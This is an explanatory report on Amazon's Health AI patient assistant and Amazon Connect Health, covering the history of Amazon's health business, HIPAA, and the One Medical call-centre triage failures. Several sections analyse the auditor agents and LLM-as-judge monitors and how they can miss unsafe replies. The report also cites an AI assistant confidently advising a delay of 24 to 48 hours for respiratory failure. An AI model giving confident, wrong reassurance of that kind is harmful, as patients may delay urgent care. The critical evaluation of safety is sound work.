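# Amazon's Health AI assistant and Amazon Connect Health

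## Background: Amazon's health business up to 2025

Amazon has two health products with similar names, Amazon Connect Health and Health AI, which are easy to confuse. Connect Health is for clinics, hospitals and the companies that write their software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, launched it on 5 March 2026. AWS divides its functions into two groups: one verifies callers' identities and manages their appointments, and the other summarises records before a visit, drafts the clinical note and proposes billing codes. A person who phones a hospital may therefore talk to Connect Health without ever having dealt with Amazon. Health AI is for patients, who go to Amazon directly to use it. It answers questions about symptoms and blood tests, and can book a visit or renew a prescription. Members of One Medical, the primary care company that Amazon owns, got it in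 January 2026, and on 10 March Amazon began opening it to all its US customers.

Related Amazon products add to the confusion over names. Amazon Connect, without the "Health", is AWS's general call-centre system, and GeekWire's *Amazon makes a new bet on healthcare AI* (2026) described Connect Health as the system's first version for a single industry. According to Digital Commerce 360, Amazon's health website also had a separate, more general assistant in January 2026, which was a trial version that people outside One Medical could use.

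### Basic terms

Amazon calls both products "agentic", which means that they use AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions as well as write text. An ordinary chatbot can tell a patient when the clinic opens, while an agent can also check the doctor's calendar, find a free slot and book it. If the agent books the wrong appointment, the mistake takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong answer does damage only if somebody believes it.

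Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that customers and Amazon itself use to run language models. A software company sends text to Bedrock and gets the model's reply, paying for what it uses instead of owning the computers that run the model. Amazon runs Health AI on Bedrock.

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' records and schedules. Epic is a widely used EHR, but One Medical wrote its own. Clinics with separate systems cannot automatically see each other's records, so networks called health information exchanges (HIEs) let separate organisations share them. If a patient moves from Boston to Denver, her new doctor may be able to pull up her Boston test results at the first visit.

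Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, as when an emergency nurse sees a man with chest pain before a boy with a sprained wrist. Escalation, for an AI product, means handing the conversation to a human. Call centres use the same word when a clerk passes a call to a clinician. Nobody can escalate a medical problem without first triaging it, at least roughly, and this causes much of the trouble described below.

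AWS labels a feature "preview" while it is on trial with a limited group of customers, and "general availability" once it is open to ordinary customers.

### Whom HIPAA binds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits how certain organisations may use and disclose information about identifiable patients, which the rules call protected health information. It applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data from one format to another, and health care providers that send information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes only cash and never sends such a transaction may therefore not be covered.

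A "business associate" is an outside person or company that handles protected health information on behalf of a HIPAA-covered entity, such as a clinic. The clinic's billing company is a business associate, and so is the cloud company that stores its records, even if nobody there looks at them. The clinic must have a written contract with each, and regulators can penalise the associate directly. The clinic doesn't need such a contract with its own receptionist, who is part of its workforce, or with the postal service, which only carries sealed envelopes.

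A covered provider may use a patient's information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking first. It needs the patient's written authorisation to sell the information or use it for most marketing. HIPAA generally applies only to covered entities and their business associates. If a patient downloads a lab result and pastes it into a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot's maker is usually neither, and the patient has to rely on other laws, chiefly consumer protection.

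Amazon counts more than 130 AWS services as "HIPAA-eligible", which means that AWS will act as a business associate for them under contract. The label is not a government certification, since the US health department does not issue one, and a clinic can still set up an eligible service carelessly.

One Medical shows how a single brand can include both a healthcare provider and its business associate. The company that Amazon bought, 1Life Healthcare, does not itself practise medicine. On completing the purchase, Amazon described it as the administrative and management company for physician-owned professional corporations that deliver the care. Those corporations are the providers, and a management company that handles records for them would ordinarily be their business associate. Amazon has since relied on this division when critics have held it responsible for what happens to One Medical's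 patients.

### From PillPack to One Medical

Amazon's health business started with PillPack, an online pharmacy that sorts medicines into packets by dose for people who take several a day. Amazon announced on 28 June 2018 that it would buy the company (Amazon, 2018). The press reported a price of about $1 billion, but Digital Commerce 360 found in Amazon's report for the third quarter of 2018 that it was about $753 million, net of PillPack's cash. On 17 November 2020, Amazon opened Amazon Pharmacy, which sells prescription medicines through the main shopping site, with free two-day delivery for members of Prime, its subscription scheme (Amazon, 2020). It kept PillPack as a separate service for people with chronic conditions.

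Amazon's pharmacy business outlasted its attempts to sell care to employers. Haven, a venture in which Amazon and other large employers tried to reduce their health costs, folded in 2021. Amazon Care began in 2019 as a pilot for Amazon staff in Seattle and combined video consultations with in-person visits, though it had no clinics. Amazon offered it to employers across the country in 2021, and by February 2022 six companies were using it, including Amazon's Whole Foods. That August, Amazon told staff it would close the service at the end of the year. In the memo, which Healthcare Dive obtained, Neil Lindsay, the head of Amazon Health Services, wrote that Amazon Care was "not a complete enough offering" for large employers.

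By then Amazon had already agreed to buy One Medical, and analysts told Healthcare Dive that the company might not have wanted two overlapping services. Amazon said, according to GeekWire, that its leaders had given up on Amazon Care's business model before the One Medical agreement and independently of it. Both explanations could be true, and in either case Amazon moved from building its own primary care service to buying one.

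Sources give two prices for One Medical, $3.49 billion and $3.9 billion, and both are correct. Amazon offered $18 a share on 21 July 2022. Day and Tozzi (2022), in *Amazon is buying a firm with medical centers across the country*, reported the "equity value", the price of all the shares, as $3.49 billion. Amazon (2022) gave a total of approximately $3.9 billion "including One Medical's net debt", meaning its debt minus its cash. The larger figure is the better measure of what the business cost because Amazon also took on that net debt of roughly $400 million.

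Amazon's purchase of One Medical closed in February 2023. Within days, Khan, Slaughter and colleagues (2023) warned in *Joint Statement of Chair Khan, Commissioner Slaughter, Commissioner Wilson, and Commissioner Bedoya*, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, that the two companies' handling of health data could break consumer protection law. One Medical had 836,000 members and 221 offices at the end of 2022, according to GeekWire. It ran two businesses. The better-known one charged $199 a year for an app, round-the-clock video consultations and easy booking at well-appointed city clinics. One Medical had bought the other, Iora Health, for $1.4 billion in 2021. Iora looked after older people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for those aged 65 and over, and its patients were used to phoning their own clinic.

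Amazon then began marketing One Medical memberships to its shoppers. In November 2023 it cut the fee for Prime members to $9 a month or $99 a year. It also merged Amazon Clinic into One Medical. Clinic was an online service that Amazon had launched in November 2022 and extended to all 50 states in August 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon consolidates Clinic telehealth service into Amazon One Medical offering*. It had connected patients with outside telehealth companies for common complaints such as pink eye and sinus infections. In June 2024 Amazon renamed the service Amazon One Medical Pay-per-visit and cut the price of a message consultation from around $35 to $29 and of a video consultation from $75 to $49. In its report on the cuts, Healthcare Dive noted that weak interest from consumers and corporate clients had hurt Amazon's health ventures and caused some to close.

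### The call centre in Tempe

The most serious published criticism of One Medical's care under Amazon appeared the same month. The Washington Post's *Leaked Documents Reveal Patient Safety Issues At Amazon’s One Medical* (2024) concerned a call centre in Tempe, Arizona, to which One Medical had begun routing calls from its older patients, formerly Iora's. Contractors from a staffing agency, who needed no medical experience, took some of the calls. A former employee said that they had two weeks of classroom training before their first call; Amazon added that two weeks of supervised calls and a week of coaching followed.

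One Medical's training documents listed 17 "red flag" symptoms, including shortness of breath and sudden headache, and call centre staff who heard one were to pass the call to the company's virtual medical team. According to an internal spreadsheet covering 19 February to 18 March 2024, the call centre booked an appointment for a patient who reported a blood clot with pain and swelling. In the next two days clinical staff flagged four more calls, including one about stomach pain with blood in the stool and another about a spike in blood pressure. On 7 March a doctor in Colorado flagged a patient with chest tightness whom the call centre had booked in for the following day, although chest pain, pressure or heaviness was the first symptom on the red flag list.

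The Post counted more than a dozen such failures among dozens of incidents in total. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, overstated this as dozens of calls that staff had failed to escalate. In a second report, on 15 July, the Post counted 16 cases labelled "failure to clinically escalate". It also reported that One Medical had given employees talking points for reassuring patients that everyone had received the care they needed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Amazon's One Medical faces scrutiny over call center practices* recounts that these talking points left out the specific errors and the missing records.

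Amazon said at first that it was confident in its safety protocol, knew of no patient who had come to harm, and took no part in One Medical's decisions about care. It had retrained the worker in the chest-tightness case. On 16 July, One Medical's chief executive, Trent Green, called the reporting "egregiously misleading" in an open letter. He wrote that the company could identify ten of the 16 cases. He said that eight of those ten claims were factually wrong and that staff could have handled the call better in the other two, though both patients got timely care at an office visit. The remaining six, he said, were too vague to match to any patient's chart. Green compared the 16 cases with nearly 200,000 patient calls and visits in the same month. He added that, since the change, the company had answered 40% more calls, picked up 95% of them in under two minutes and received 97% positive feedback.

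The dispute over the individual cases is hard to settle from outside because the charts are private. The 200,000 figure is the wrong denominator for a failure rate because it includes visits as well as calls, and most calls to a doctor's office aren't urgent. Calculating how often escalation failed would require the number of calls in which an older patient described a red-flag symptom, which neither side published. The spreadsheet may also undercount failures, because it could include only cases that a clinician noticed and recorded. Green's three service figures don't measure whether urgent calls were escalated. All three would improve if a clerk answered in ten seconds and pleasantly booked a patient with chest tightness for the next day. In PBS News Hour's *Patient safety concerns arise over Amazon’s One Medical* (2024), the Post's reporter, Caroline O'Donovan, said patients and staff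 had told her that getting a call answered faster was different from getting the problem solved.

It is also unclear how far Amazon was to blame. Green wrote that One Medical had started centralising the phones for older patients before the acquisition and independently of it, having done so for its other offices in 2020. One Medical phone staff had told NPR (2021) about strict daily call targets before Amazon owned the company. Green also pointed out that administrative staff, not clinicians, had answered the phones under the old arrangement. That is a fair point, although a receptionist who works near the doctor can ask questions in person.

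The Colorado doctor worried that the call-centre staff did not "understand that they are triaging patients themselves". Green insisted in the letter that these workers provide no medical care. That was formally true, but anyone who gives a caller an appointment tomorrow is deciding that the caller can wait until then. Even with a list of urgent symptoms, staff have to recognise a symptom in whatever words an 80-year-old uses for it, stop the booking, and get a clinician on the line at once. Staff who had the list in their training materials missed some of these calls, at least two by the company's own admission. An AI agent that books appointments is also triaging patients.

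### AI tools before 2026

Amazon's AI work in health care began with doctors' paperwork. AWS released AWS HealthScribe in preview on 26 July 2023 (AWS, 2023) and made it generally available on 27 November (AWS, 2023). It was a component for companies that write clinical software, so most doctors would use it inside another company's product. Fierce Healthcare's *AWS rolls out generative AI service for healthcare documentation software* reported that it ran on Bedrock.

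HealthScribe turned a recording of a consultation into a transcript that marked which speaker was the clinician and which was the patient. It sorted the conversation into small talk, "subjective" matter (what the patient reports feeling) and "objective" matter (what the clinician measures or observes), and picked out medical terms such as conditions and medicines. It then drafted a preliminary note under the usual headings, from the reason for the visit to the plan. Every sentence of the draft carried a reference to the part of the transcript it was based on, so a clinician could check it without listening to the whole recording. Connect Health has a broader version of this feature, called "evidence mapping". The references make checking quicker, but a clinician still has to do it, and they cannot show what the draft has left out.

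In October 2024, One Medical introduced a group of AI tools for its clinicians, including HealthScribe, which drafted visit notes (Hagen, 2024). Other tools summarised records from outside One Medical, drafted replies to patients' messages, and routed tasks to the appropriate team member, such as a doctor, pharmacist or office administrator. Clinicians reviewed the notes and could edit the messages before sending them. Because One Medical owns its EHR, Amazon's engineers could change the tools inside it as they went, which is harder for an outside supplier to a hospital that uses Epic. Amazon wrote that it was using technology "to reduce administrative tasks by 40%, compared to industry standards". It did not specify the standard or the method of measurement, or make clear whether 40% was a result or a goal, so the figure is of little use.

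Until early 2025, the users were professionals, who could catch a bad draft before it reached anyone. One Medical then gave selected members a trial version (beta) of a health assistant that patients used directly, which became Health AI. It stayed in beta for about a year, until its release to all members on 21 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds AI Assistant to One Medical App*. Amazon said when it announced the release that it had collected feedback from members and clinicians during the trial. It did not say how many people had taken part, how often the assistant had referred them to a clinician, or how often it should have done so.

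Amazon turned to patients' phone calls last. In November 2025, AWS opened a preview of AI agents for health care in Amazon Connect to US customers who requested access. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* describes agents that verify who is calling, then find, offer and book an appointment directly in the provider's EHR. These are roughly the same calls that went to Tempe. AWS said appointment calls make up half of all patient calls on average, so the agents could save a lot of staff time.

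AWS designed the agents to transfer a call to clinical staff immediately at any sign of a medical concern, and to human staff when a caller grew frustrated, had trouble with the language or had special requirements. In AWS's example, a patient books an appointment and then asks for a room with wheelchair access. The agent transfers the call to a member of staff with a summary, so the patient doesn't have to repeat everything. The design is sensible, but the example is an easy case because the request is explicit and a delay of a few minutes does no harm. The call of 7 March 2024 is a harder test because it ended in a successful booking, and the calendar entry would have looked like any other.

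## January to March 2026: Health AI opens to all US customers

Amazon released Health AI in two steps, seven weeks apart. On 21 January 2026 it added the assistant to the app for all One Medical members. Amazon told members who did not want to use it to tap "Home" for the standard app, which suggests that the app opened on the assistant by default. One Medical already held members' records, so Health AI could take account of their lab results, vaccinations and current medicines from the first question. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) identified this as the difference between Health AI and a standard symptom checker. Health AI could also book an appointment with the member's One Medical clinician, often for the same or next day, or offer an immediate video call.

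Healthcare Dive reported two examples Amazon gave of the safeguards in this version. If a member has recurring urinary tract infections, the assistant recommends an in-person visit instead of a virtual one. If a member asks about taking a new supplement, it checks her prescriptions, recent lab tests and health conditions, and sends complex interactions to a clinician. These are fairly easy cases, because the assistant can find the relevant facts in the member's record. If a member mentions "a funny feeling" in his chest, his record may not help, so the assistant has to recognise the danger from his words, as the staff in Tempe had to. Each conversation carried a label warning that the assistant occasionally makes mistakes and that its answers do not replace a provider's advice.

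Interest in AI symptom checkers among millennials and Generation Z rose from 26% in 2024 to 39% in 2025, according to data from Arielle Trzcinski, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who was quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*.

The second step began on Tuesday 10 March, when the assistant first became available through Amazon.com and the main Amazon app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Scales Health AI Assistant to All US Customers*. Users no longer needed a One Medical membership, and they didn't need Prime either. Amazon asked customers to join a waitlist and promised to email them when they could use the assistant. It planned to add people over "the coming weeks" and aimed to reach all US customers "soon".

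Anyone in the US could sign up for Health AI on 10 March, but not everyone who signed up could use it that day. Some press reports described it as open to everyone before it was. The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) appeared the following day. TechTarget's *Amazon expands Health AI chatbot to all customers* correctly reported that Amazon hoped to reach all users soon, but it also carries a correction stating that the expansion covers all customers.

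Amazon does not appear to have announced when the waitlist ended, so only the start of the wider opening can be dated firmly. In its first-quarter results on 29 April, Amazon (2026) listed Health AI among its launches on the US app and website but did not mention a waitlist or a completion date.

The March opening also brought in users who were not One Medical members. Members have a primary care clinic that keeps their records, but a shopper who finds Health AI while buying vitamins may have no regular doctor, and Amazon may have no information about her health other than that purchase.

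### What it does with and without medical records

A new user creates an individual Amazon health profile, confirms it with two-step authentication on a phone and types a question into a chat box. Amazon says Health AI can answer general questions without medical records, such as what a type of blood test measures or what a drug's common side effects are.

To get personal answers, users must let One Medical fetch their records through the health information exchange, under terms that raise privacy questions. These records can include medical history, medicines, lab results and clinical notes. Health AI can also draw on relevant Amazon purchases, such as a blood pressure monitor. It can then explain users' results and diagnoses, and answer questions about symptoms in light of their history. In Amazon's example, a patient with asthma develops a cough during flu season. The assistant takes into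 account the patient's asthma, current medicines and past flare-ups, and asks follow-up questions to tell a routine cough from something more serious.

Access to medical records can help the assistant answer questions such as one of Amazon's samples, "What allergy medications are safe with my current prescriptions?" The assistant can start from the prescription list kept by the user's doctors. Otherwise, she has to list every prescription herself, and the answer may be wrong if she forgets one. She still needs to check the doctors' list, since it can have errors, such as a drug she stopped taking last year.

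Prakash Bulusu, chief technology officer at Amazon Health Services, gave another example from his own use in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*. After his annual physical at One Medical, he forgot about the blood tests that went with it. Health AI brought them up in his first session, and he booked the appointment. One executive's anecdote doesn't show how well the product works in general, but it does show a use for records that needs little medical judgment, since software only has to detect that a doctor ordered a test and no result came back.

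Health AI can arrange several things as well as answer questions:

- It can connect the user to a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person.
- It can help with a prescription renewal by sending the request to a One Medical clinician, after which the user picks Amazon Pharmacy or any other pharmacy.
- It can recommend health products from Amazon's shop, if the user asks for them.

Amazon is less clear about which of these actions require access to records. One Medical partners with hospital groups, including Rush in Chicago and Cleveland Clinic, for patients who need a specialist. In March, Amazon said it was still building a Health AI that would follow patients into those hospitals. Booking with doctors outside One Medical came later in the year, as *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable Across Gemini* (Pennic, 2026) reported in September.

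Amazon says Health AI is not intended for diagnosis or treatment without the support of a care provider. In the same announcement, it says the assistant can explain what a user's symptoms might mean and help her decide what to do next. These statements are compatible only if diagnosis is defined narrowly. A user who learns that her cough is probably routine, and so doesn't seek care, has received the most important part of a diagnosis without a clinician's involvement.

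Many conversations do end there, and Amazon counts this as a success. Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, told Fierce Healthcare that the assistant could meet many people's needs without a physician, especially if they shared their records. He said members were "getting their needs met with a very high rate of success", but the article gives no rate and no definition of success. If Amazon measured success by users' own feedback, it would miss the most dangerous kind of failure, because people who get wrong but reassuring advice are also satisfied, at least for a while. Diamond was more specific about what people use the assistant for in MedCity News' *Amazon One Medical CMO*, where he said they were booking appointments, renewing prescriptions, making sense of lab results, and evaluating symptoms to decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage.

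### Five free consultations, then $29

Amazon launched the public version with an introductory offer. Eligible Prime members who use Health AI get up to five free consultations with a One Medical clinician, by message rather than video. The consultations cover more than 30 common conditions, including colds and flu, acid reflux, pink eye, urinary tract infections and hair loss. Everyone else pays $29 per consultation, so Amazon values the five at $145. Patients can send unlimited follow-up messages for 14 days after receiving a treatment plan.

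These consultations are part of Pay-per-visit, the one-off service that Amazon had built from Amazon Clinic. Amazon recommends it for people who live far from a One Medical office, or who already have a doctor but want quick treatment for a single problem. People who expect to need more care can buy a One Medical membership, and Prime members can add up to five relatives for $66 a year each.

The free offer has more exceptions than the launch publicity suggested. Fierce Healthcare reported in its headline that Amazon was expanding free virtual care to 200 million Prime members. Amazon's *Health AI Introductory Offer* limits it to members aged 18 to 64 who do not have a government health plan such as Medicare, Medicaid or TriCare, the military scheme. Members also cannot be in any of ten states at the time of treatment: Alaska, Arkansas, Delaware, Hawaii, Indiana, Kansas, Mississippi, New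 Mexico, Vermont or West Virginia. The limit of five applies to each Prime account, so family members on the same account share the five. They must be used in 2026, and Amazon can end the offer sooner.

People on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, don't qualify for the offer, even if they have Prime Access, Amazon's discounted membership for customers who verify their income. Yet Amazon's announcement said the offer would make care more accessible to Prime Access members. People aged 65 and over, who were the patients in the Tempe dispute and tend to have more questions for a doctor, don't qualify either.

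Amazon has been fairly open about wanting the assistant to bring One Medical new patients. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that it made sense to offer the assistant far more widely, particularly to introduce people to One Medical's care. He told Healthcare Dive that Amazon hoped the link to a national network of clinicians would set the assistant apart from other chatbots. Trzcinski thought that traditional clinics should worry. In Forrester's data, 26% of consumers would trust a tool from their own health care provider for initial guidance, and 28% would trust a public AI tool, so a patient's own clinic has no advantage in trust. She said that clinics that delay offering such tools risk losing influence over where patients go.

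The early figures fit this view but don't prove it. In the April results, Amazon said that virtual care visits had nearly tripled in a year and that most of them now came through Health AI. Health AI didn't necessarily cause all of those visits, because some patients would have found Pay-per-visit anyway, and some came because the visit was free. Amazon gave no absolute numbers. It also didn't say how many free users later paid for a visit or a membership, which would show whether the recruitment is working.

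This arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the company whose software helps a user decide whether she needs a clinician also sells the clinician's time. Amazon gains if the assistant refers too many people to paid visits, but each referral to a free visit costs it money now in the hope of gaining a customer later. Referring too many people is medically safer than referring too few, as long as they are sent to the right place. Amazon tells patients not to use Pay-per-visit for emergencies or urgent medical matters, so the assistant needs to quickly direct a user with severe chest pain to emergency care rather than Amazon's own service.

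### Several agents in one assistant

Users see one chat window, but Amazon describes Health AI as a system of several AI agents. A core agent talks to the patient and can hand specific workflows to sub-agents while continuing the conversation. Auditor agents review conversations in real time, and sentinel agents monitor the whole system. The system can also escalate to human clinicians for clinical review.

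Dividing the work this way helps because an agent with one narrow task needs fewer instructions and tools, and developers can test it separately. The core agent has to make each reply helpful, friendly and safe, so an auditor has the easier job of only looking for what is wrong with it.

Diamond told Healthcare Dive that Amazon uses a "large language model as a judge". In this common technique, a second model assesses a conversation against set criteria, which might include whether the assistant asked a patient with a headache how suddenly it came on. The technique is cheap enough to apply to every conversation, which would be too many for a team of doctors to read. Its main weakness is that language models can make the same mistakes. If the core agent does not recognize an odd phrase as a description of a stroke symptom, a judge built on the same or a similar model may well miss it too.

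Amazon has said too little about the auditors to show how much protection they give. "In real time" could mean that an auditor can stop a bad reply before the patient reads it, or that it flags the reply a few seconds afterwards. The difference matters most for urgent symptoms, such as when a patient reads that his chest pain can wait until morning and closes the app. Amazon also has not explained what the sentinels look for. It may not use these names consistently, since Bulusu's post, as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, lists "functional agents, subagents, inspectors auditors and judges" but no sentinels.

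Amazon has not named the models either. It says that Health AI runs on Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it can use different models for different tasks. Amazon also says it trains "Health AI models" on patterns from conversations, without directly identifying information, so at least some of the models may be its own or modified versions of other companies' models. Because the models are unnamed, outsiders can't look up how they perform on public medical tests. Amazon can also replace a model without users knowing, and safety results for the old combination of models may not hold for the new one.

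### An illustration: a high cholesterol result

This hypothetical example follows steps that Amazon has described. Dana is 48, lives in Ohio, has insurance through her employer and belongs to Prime but not to One Medical. Her latest blood test shows high LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries. She joins the waitlist, gets the email, sets up her health profile and gives One Medical permission to fetch her records.

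Dana asks the assistant to explain her cholesterol results and what they mean for her, which is nearly word for word one of Amazon's sample questions. The core agent answers using her lab result, diagnoses and medicines, and it can ask follow-up questions. Auditor agents review the conversation as it happens. The system is designed to direct her to a human provider if it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation.

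Dana then asks whether she should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Health AI is not supposed to decide treatment by itself, so it offers to connect her to a One Medical clinician, and she chooses a message consultation. A sub-agent might arrange this, though Amazon hasn't published a list of its sub-agents. This is the first of Dana's five free consultations. The clinician decides whether to prescribe the statin. If she does, Dana chooses the pharmacy and can send further questions for 14 days.

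Before the consultation, Dana also has to choose whether the clinician will see a summary of her chat. If she agrees, One Medical combines it with information from her record, such as medicines and allergies. Diamond defended the right to refuse, telling Fierce Healthcare that some people tell an AI things they would not be comfortable telling even their own primary care doctor. That is a good reason to offer the choice, but if Dana told the assistant that she drinks heavily and then withheld the summary, the clinician could prescribe a statin without knowing about her drinking, which is relevant to the drug's safety.

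Amazon's published examples of the 30-odd conditions do not include high cholesterol, so the message service may not cover it. In that case Dana would need a scheduled appointment, which Amazon says One Medical offers to people without a membership.

### Amazon's safety testing

Amazon cites tests before the launch and monitoring since then as evidence that Health AI is safe. It says its clinical team tested the assistant before the launch on "an extensive range of synthetically generated conversations" about clinical safety, emergency response and compliance. For safety-critical decisions, Amazon also required the assistant to reach at least a "clinician-level" standard before its release.

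In a synthetic conversation, the patient is invented, and a language model usually writes the patient's lines from a description of the case. Developers can simulate thousands of heart attacks and overdoses without putting anyone at risk, and they know the right answer in advance because they wrote the case. But invented patients tend to describe their symptoms better than real ones, who leave things out, play down the pain or mention the important part last. MedCity News reported that Amazon based the conversations on One Medical's primary care data, which should make them more realistic. They may still be less like the conversations of people who have never been One Medical patients, whom Amazon began to admit in March.

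Reports describe the size of the test differently. Healthcare Dive wrote that Amazon had tested the assistant on hundreds of thousands of synthetic clinical scenarios. MedCity News wrote that Amazon had both trained and tested it on hundreds of thousands of synthetic conversations. Diamond, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, cited "many hundreds of thousands of interactions", including both simulated ones and real ones with One Medical members. These accounts could all be true, but if Amazon used the same conversations, or close variants of them, for both training and testing, the scores would overstate the assistant's performance. Developers normally prevent this by keeping a separate set of test cases. Amazon may well have done so, but it has not said whether it did.

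Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that "every interaction is being evaluated" by software. Only a fraction of the conversations go to a group of human clinicians, who supervise the safety programme. He called the assistant's performance "really extraordinary" and said that Amazon holds it to standards at least as high as those for human clinicians.

One Medical's clinical leaders helped design the assistant, Amazon's clinical team tested it, clinicians review the conversations it passes to them, and One Medical's practitioners treat the patients it refers. TechTarget called the direct route to a clinician a key safeguard, and it is an advantage over a chatbot that can only tell people to see a doctor. However, it protects only the patients the assistant refers, and all the clinicians who have vouched for the system work for or with Amazon.

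Amazon appears to have published no test conversations, scores or error rates, so readers cannot tell what "clinician-level" means. Amazon has not said which clinicians it compared the assistant with, whether they answered the same cases, or which decisions count as safety-critical. Because emergencies are rare, an overall score could look high even if the assistant missed many of them. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 test conversations describe an emergency, and that the assistant misses 100 of those but gets everything else right. It would be 99.9% accurate but miss one emergency in ten.

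Judging the assistant also requires knowing how often it sends people to an emergency department unnecessarily, because an assistant that sent everyone there would never miss an emergency but would be useless. Doctors therefore judge a triage method by both its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it recognises, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly treats as non-emergencies. Amazon has given neither figure for the assistant or for the clinicians it has to match.

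The rule that sends uncertain cases to a clinician also has a gap, because it works only when the system can detect that it is unsure, and language models are often wrong without any sign of doubt. Healthcare Dive's March article mentioned research in which a rival assistant, ChatGPT Health, told a patient going into respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The rule would not catch a mistake like that if the system had rated its answer as certain.

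Monitoring by software has a similar limit. If Health AI mishandles 100 urgent conversations and the automated reviewer flags 80 of them, clinicians never see the other 20. A fall in the share of conversations sent for human review could mean that the assistant has improved or that the reviewer flags problems less readily. Amazon could find out which by having clinicians read a random sample of the conversations that the software passed as safe. This is ordinary practice in quality control, and Amazon may be doing it, but it hasn't said so or published a result.

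Amazon's description had changed little by the autumn. On 17 November 2026, Will Kimbrough, chief clinical AI officer at Amazon Health Services, spoke about Health AI at HLTH USA, a health industry conference in Las Vegas. According to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026), he described extensive testing, AI systems that monitor conversations for potentially unsafe responses, and continuing review by human clinicians. "Trust and safety are the product," he said. His account indicates that people were still reviewing conversations eight months after the public launch, although a company looking for savings might have cut that review first. The article includes no error rates.

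By then Amazon also had access to evidence from real patients. Many users had let One Medical fetch their records, which can show what happened after a conversation. Amazon could count how many people went to an emergency department within three days of Health AI advising them to stay at home, and compare them with similar patients who had asked a One Medical nurse or doctor instead. The count would be imperfect, because records arrive late and some hospital visits are unrelated to the earlier question, but it would still be better evidence of safety than conversations with synthetic patients.

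## March 2026: how Health AI obtains medical records and what Amazon may do with them

A doctor's practice can ask a hospital for a person's medical records, which a shop ordinarily can't do, so Health AI's users give their permission to One Medical rather than to Amazon's shop. The distinction matters legally because the rules for a piece of health information depend on which part of Amazon holds it and why.

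### Which network, and whose records

There are many health information exchanges, but Amazon describes its source as a single one, "the nationwide secure system for sharing patient medical data". Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care* refers to state exchanges, and Diamond told Healthcare Dive that Amazon is connected to all the major regional ones. One Medical's *Health Information Exchange*, a general help page for its patients, names Carequality, a national network, and networks that One Medical shares with hospital partners such as Emory Healthcare. These accounts are compatible, since regional networks can also exchange records through a national one. Carequality is probably the main route for Health AI, though Amazon hasn't confirmed this. Fox News reported that the assistant can reach records from hundreds of thousands of providers.

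The two-step authentication on a user's health profile shows that she controls her phone, but not that she is the patient whose records a hospital holds. The US has no national patient number, so exchanges generally match people by details such as name, birth date and address, all of which an estranged husband would know. Some online health services ask for a photo of a driving licence to guard against impersonation. Amazon's announcement mentions only "a clear consent process", which may or may not include such a check.

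### Treatment, or the patient's own request

An exchange can transmit medical records on different legal grounds. HIPAA doesn't require a patient's written permission when one provider requests her records from another to treat her. A patient can also use her legal right to see her records to have them sent to an app she chooses, in which case HIPAA may not apply to the app's maker.

Amazon appears to rely on treatment as its basis for obtaining records. The privacy notice for its health businesses (Amazon, 2025) lists obtaining information from exchanges under treatment, among the things Amazon may do without written authorisation. Similarly, under the medical terms for Pay-per-visit, a patient who uses the service lets One Medical request her medication history, which Amazon says providers can do for treatment purposes. If Health AI works the same way, Amazon is asking its users for a permission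 that HIPAA doesn't strictly require.

That reasoning is sound for One Medical members, who are patients. It is weaker for a shopper who has never spoken to a One Medical clinician and wants to know what her iron result means. Amazon says the assistant isn't meant to treat her by itself, so if no clinician is treating her yet, a request for her records is less clearly for treatment. One Medical could argue that it is preparing to care for her, and her consent makes the request hard to object to ethically, but Amazon hasn't explained its legal position.

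Hospitals and EHR companies care about the stated purpose of a records request because they usually can't check it before releasing a file. In a lawsuit over alleged misuse of records, the EHR company Epic accused SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 of them for financial gain. Olsen (2026) reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic had dropped its claims against SelfRx, which said it did not know who had taken the records. The case isn't about Amazon, but disputes like it could make clinics more wary of requests from any company whose users aren't clearly its patients.

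### Withdrawing permission

One Medical members can turn off exchange sharing in their account settings in the app or on the website. One Medical warns that it can't retract information it has already shared.

The instructions for people without a membership are less convenient. Where the law requires Amazon to get written authorisation, the patient can revoke it by emailing the privacy office. The revocation takes effect immediately but doesn't apply to information Amazon has already used or disclosed. Under the Pay-per-visit terms, a patient withdraws her permissions by no longer seeking care through the service, but this doesn't affect the file One Medical already has. She can ask for deletion, but Amazon says the law requires it to keep some information, such as prescription records and visit notes.

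She can also request a list of everyone Amazon has disclosed her information to in the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, so it probably wouldn't show which clinics had received her records through an exchange. If she asks Amazon to limit how it uses her information, Amazon can refuse, but it must agree not to tell her insurer about a service she paid for in full herself. Pay-per-visit doesn't take insurance, so patients who pay the $29 can insist on this.

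Amazon One Medical's *Privacy FAQs, Terms of Use, and Privacy Practices* says the company doesn't, by default, share former customers' data from Amazon Clinic, the service that became Pay-per-visit, with One Medical. But anyone who uses Pay-per-visit agrees to the transfer in its terms. For example, a man who had a Clinic visit about erectile dysfunction in 2023 may give One Medical the history of that visit when he uses a free consultation about pink eye.

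### Missing, old and wrong records

Even a successful request can return an incomplete file. Some clinics don't take part in any exchange, and some patients have opted out at a previous doctor's office. Providers need a separate authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, and state and federal laws put extra limits on some other records. Medicines bought without a prescription may not be recorded anywhere.

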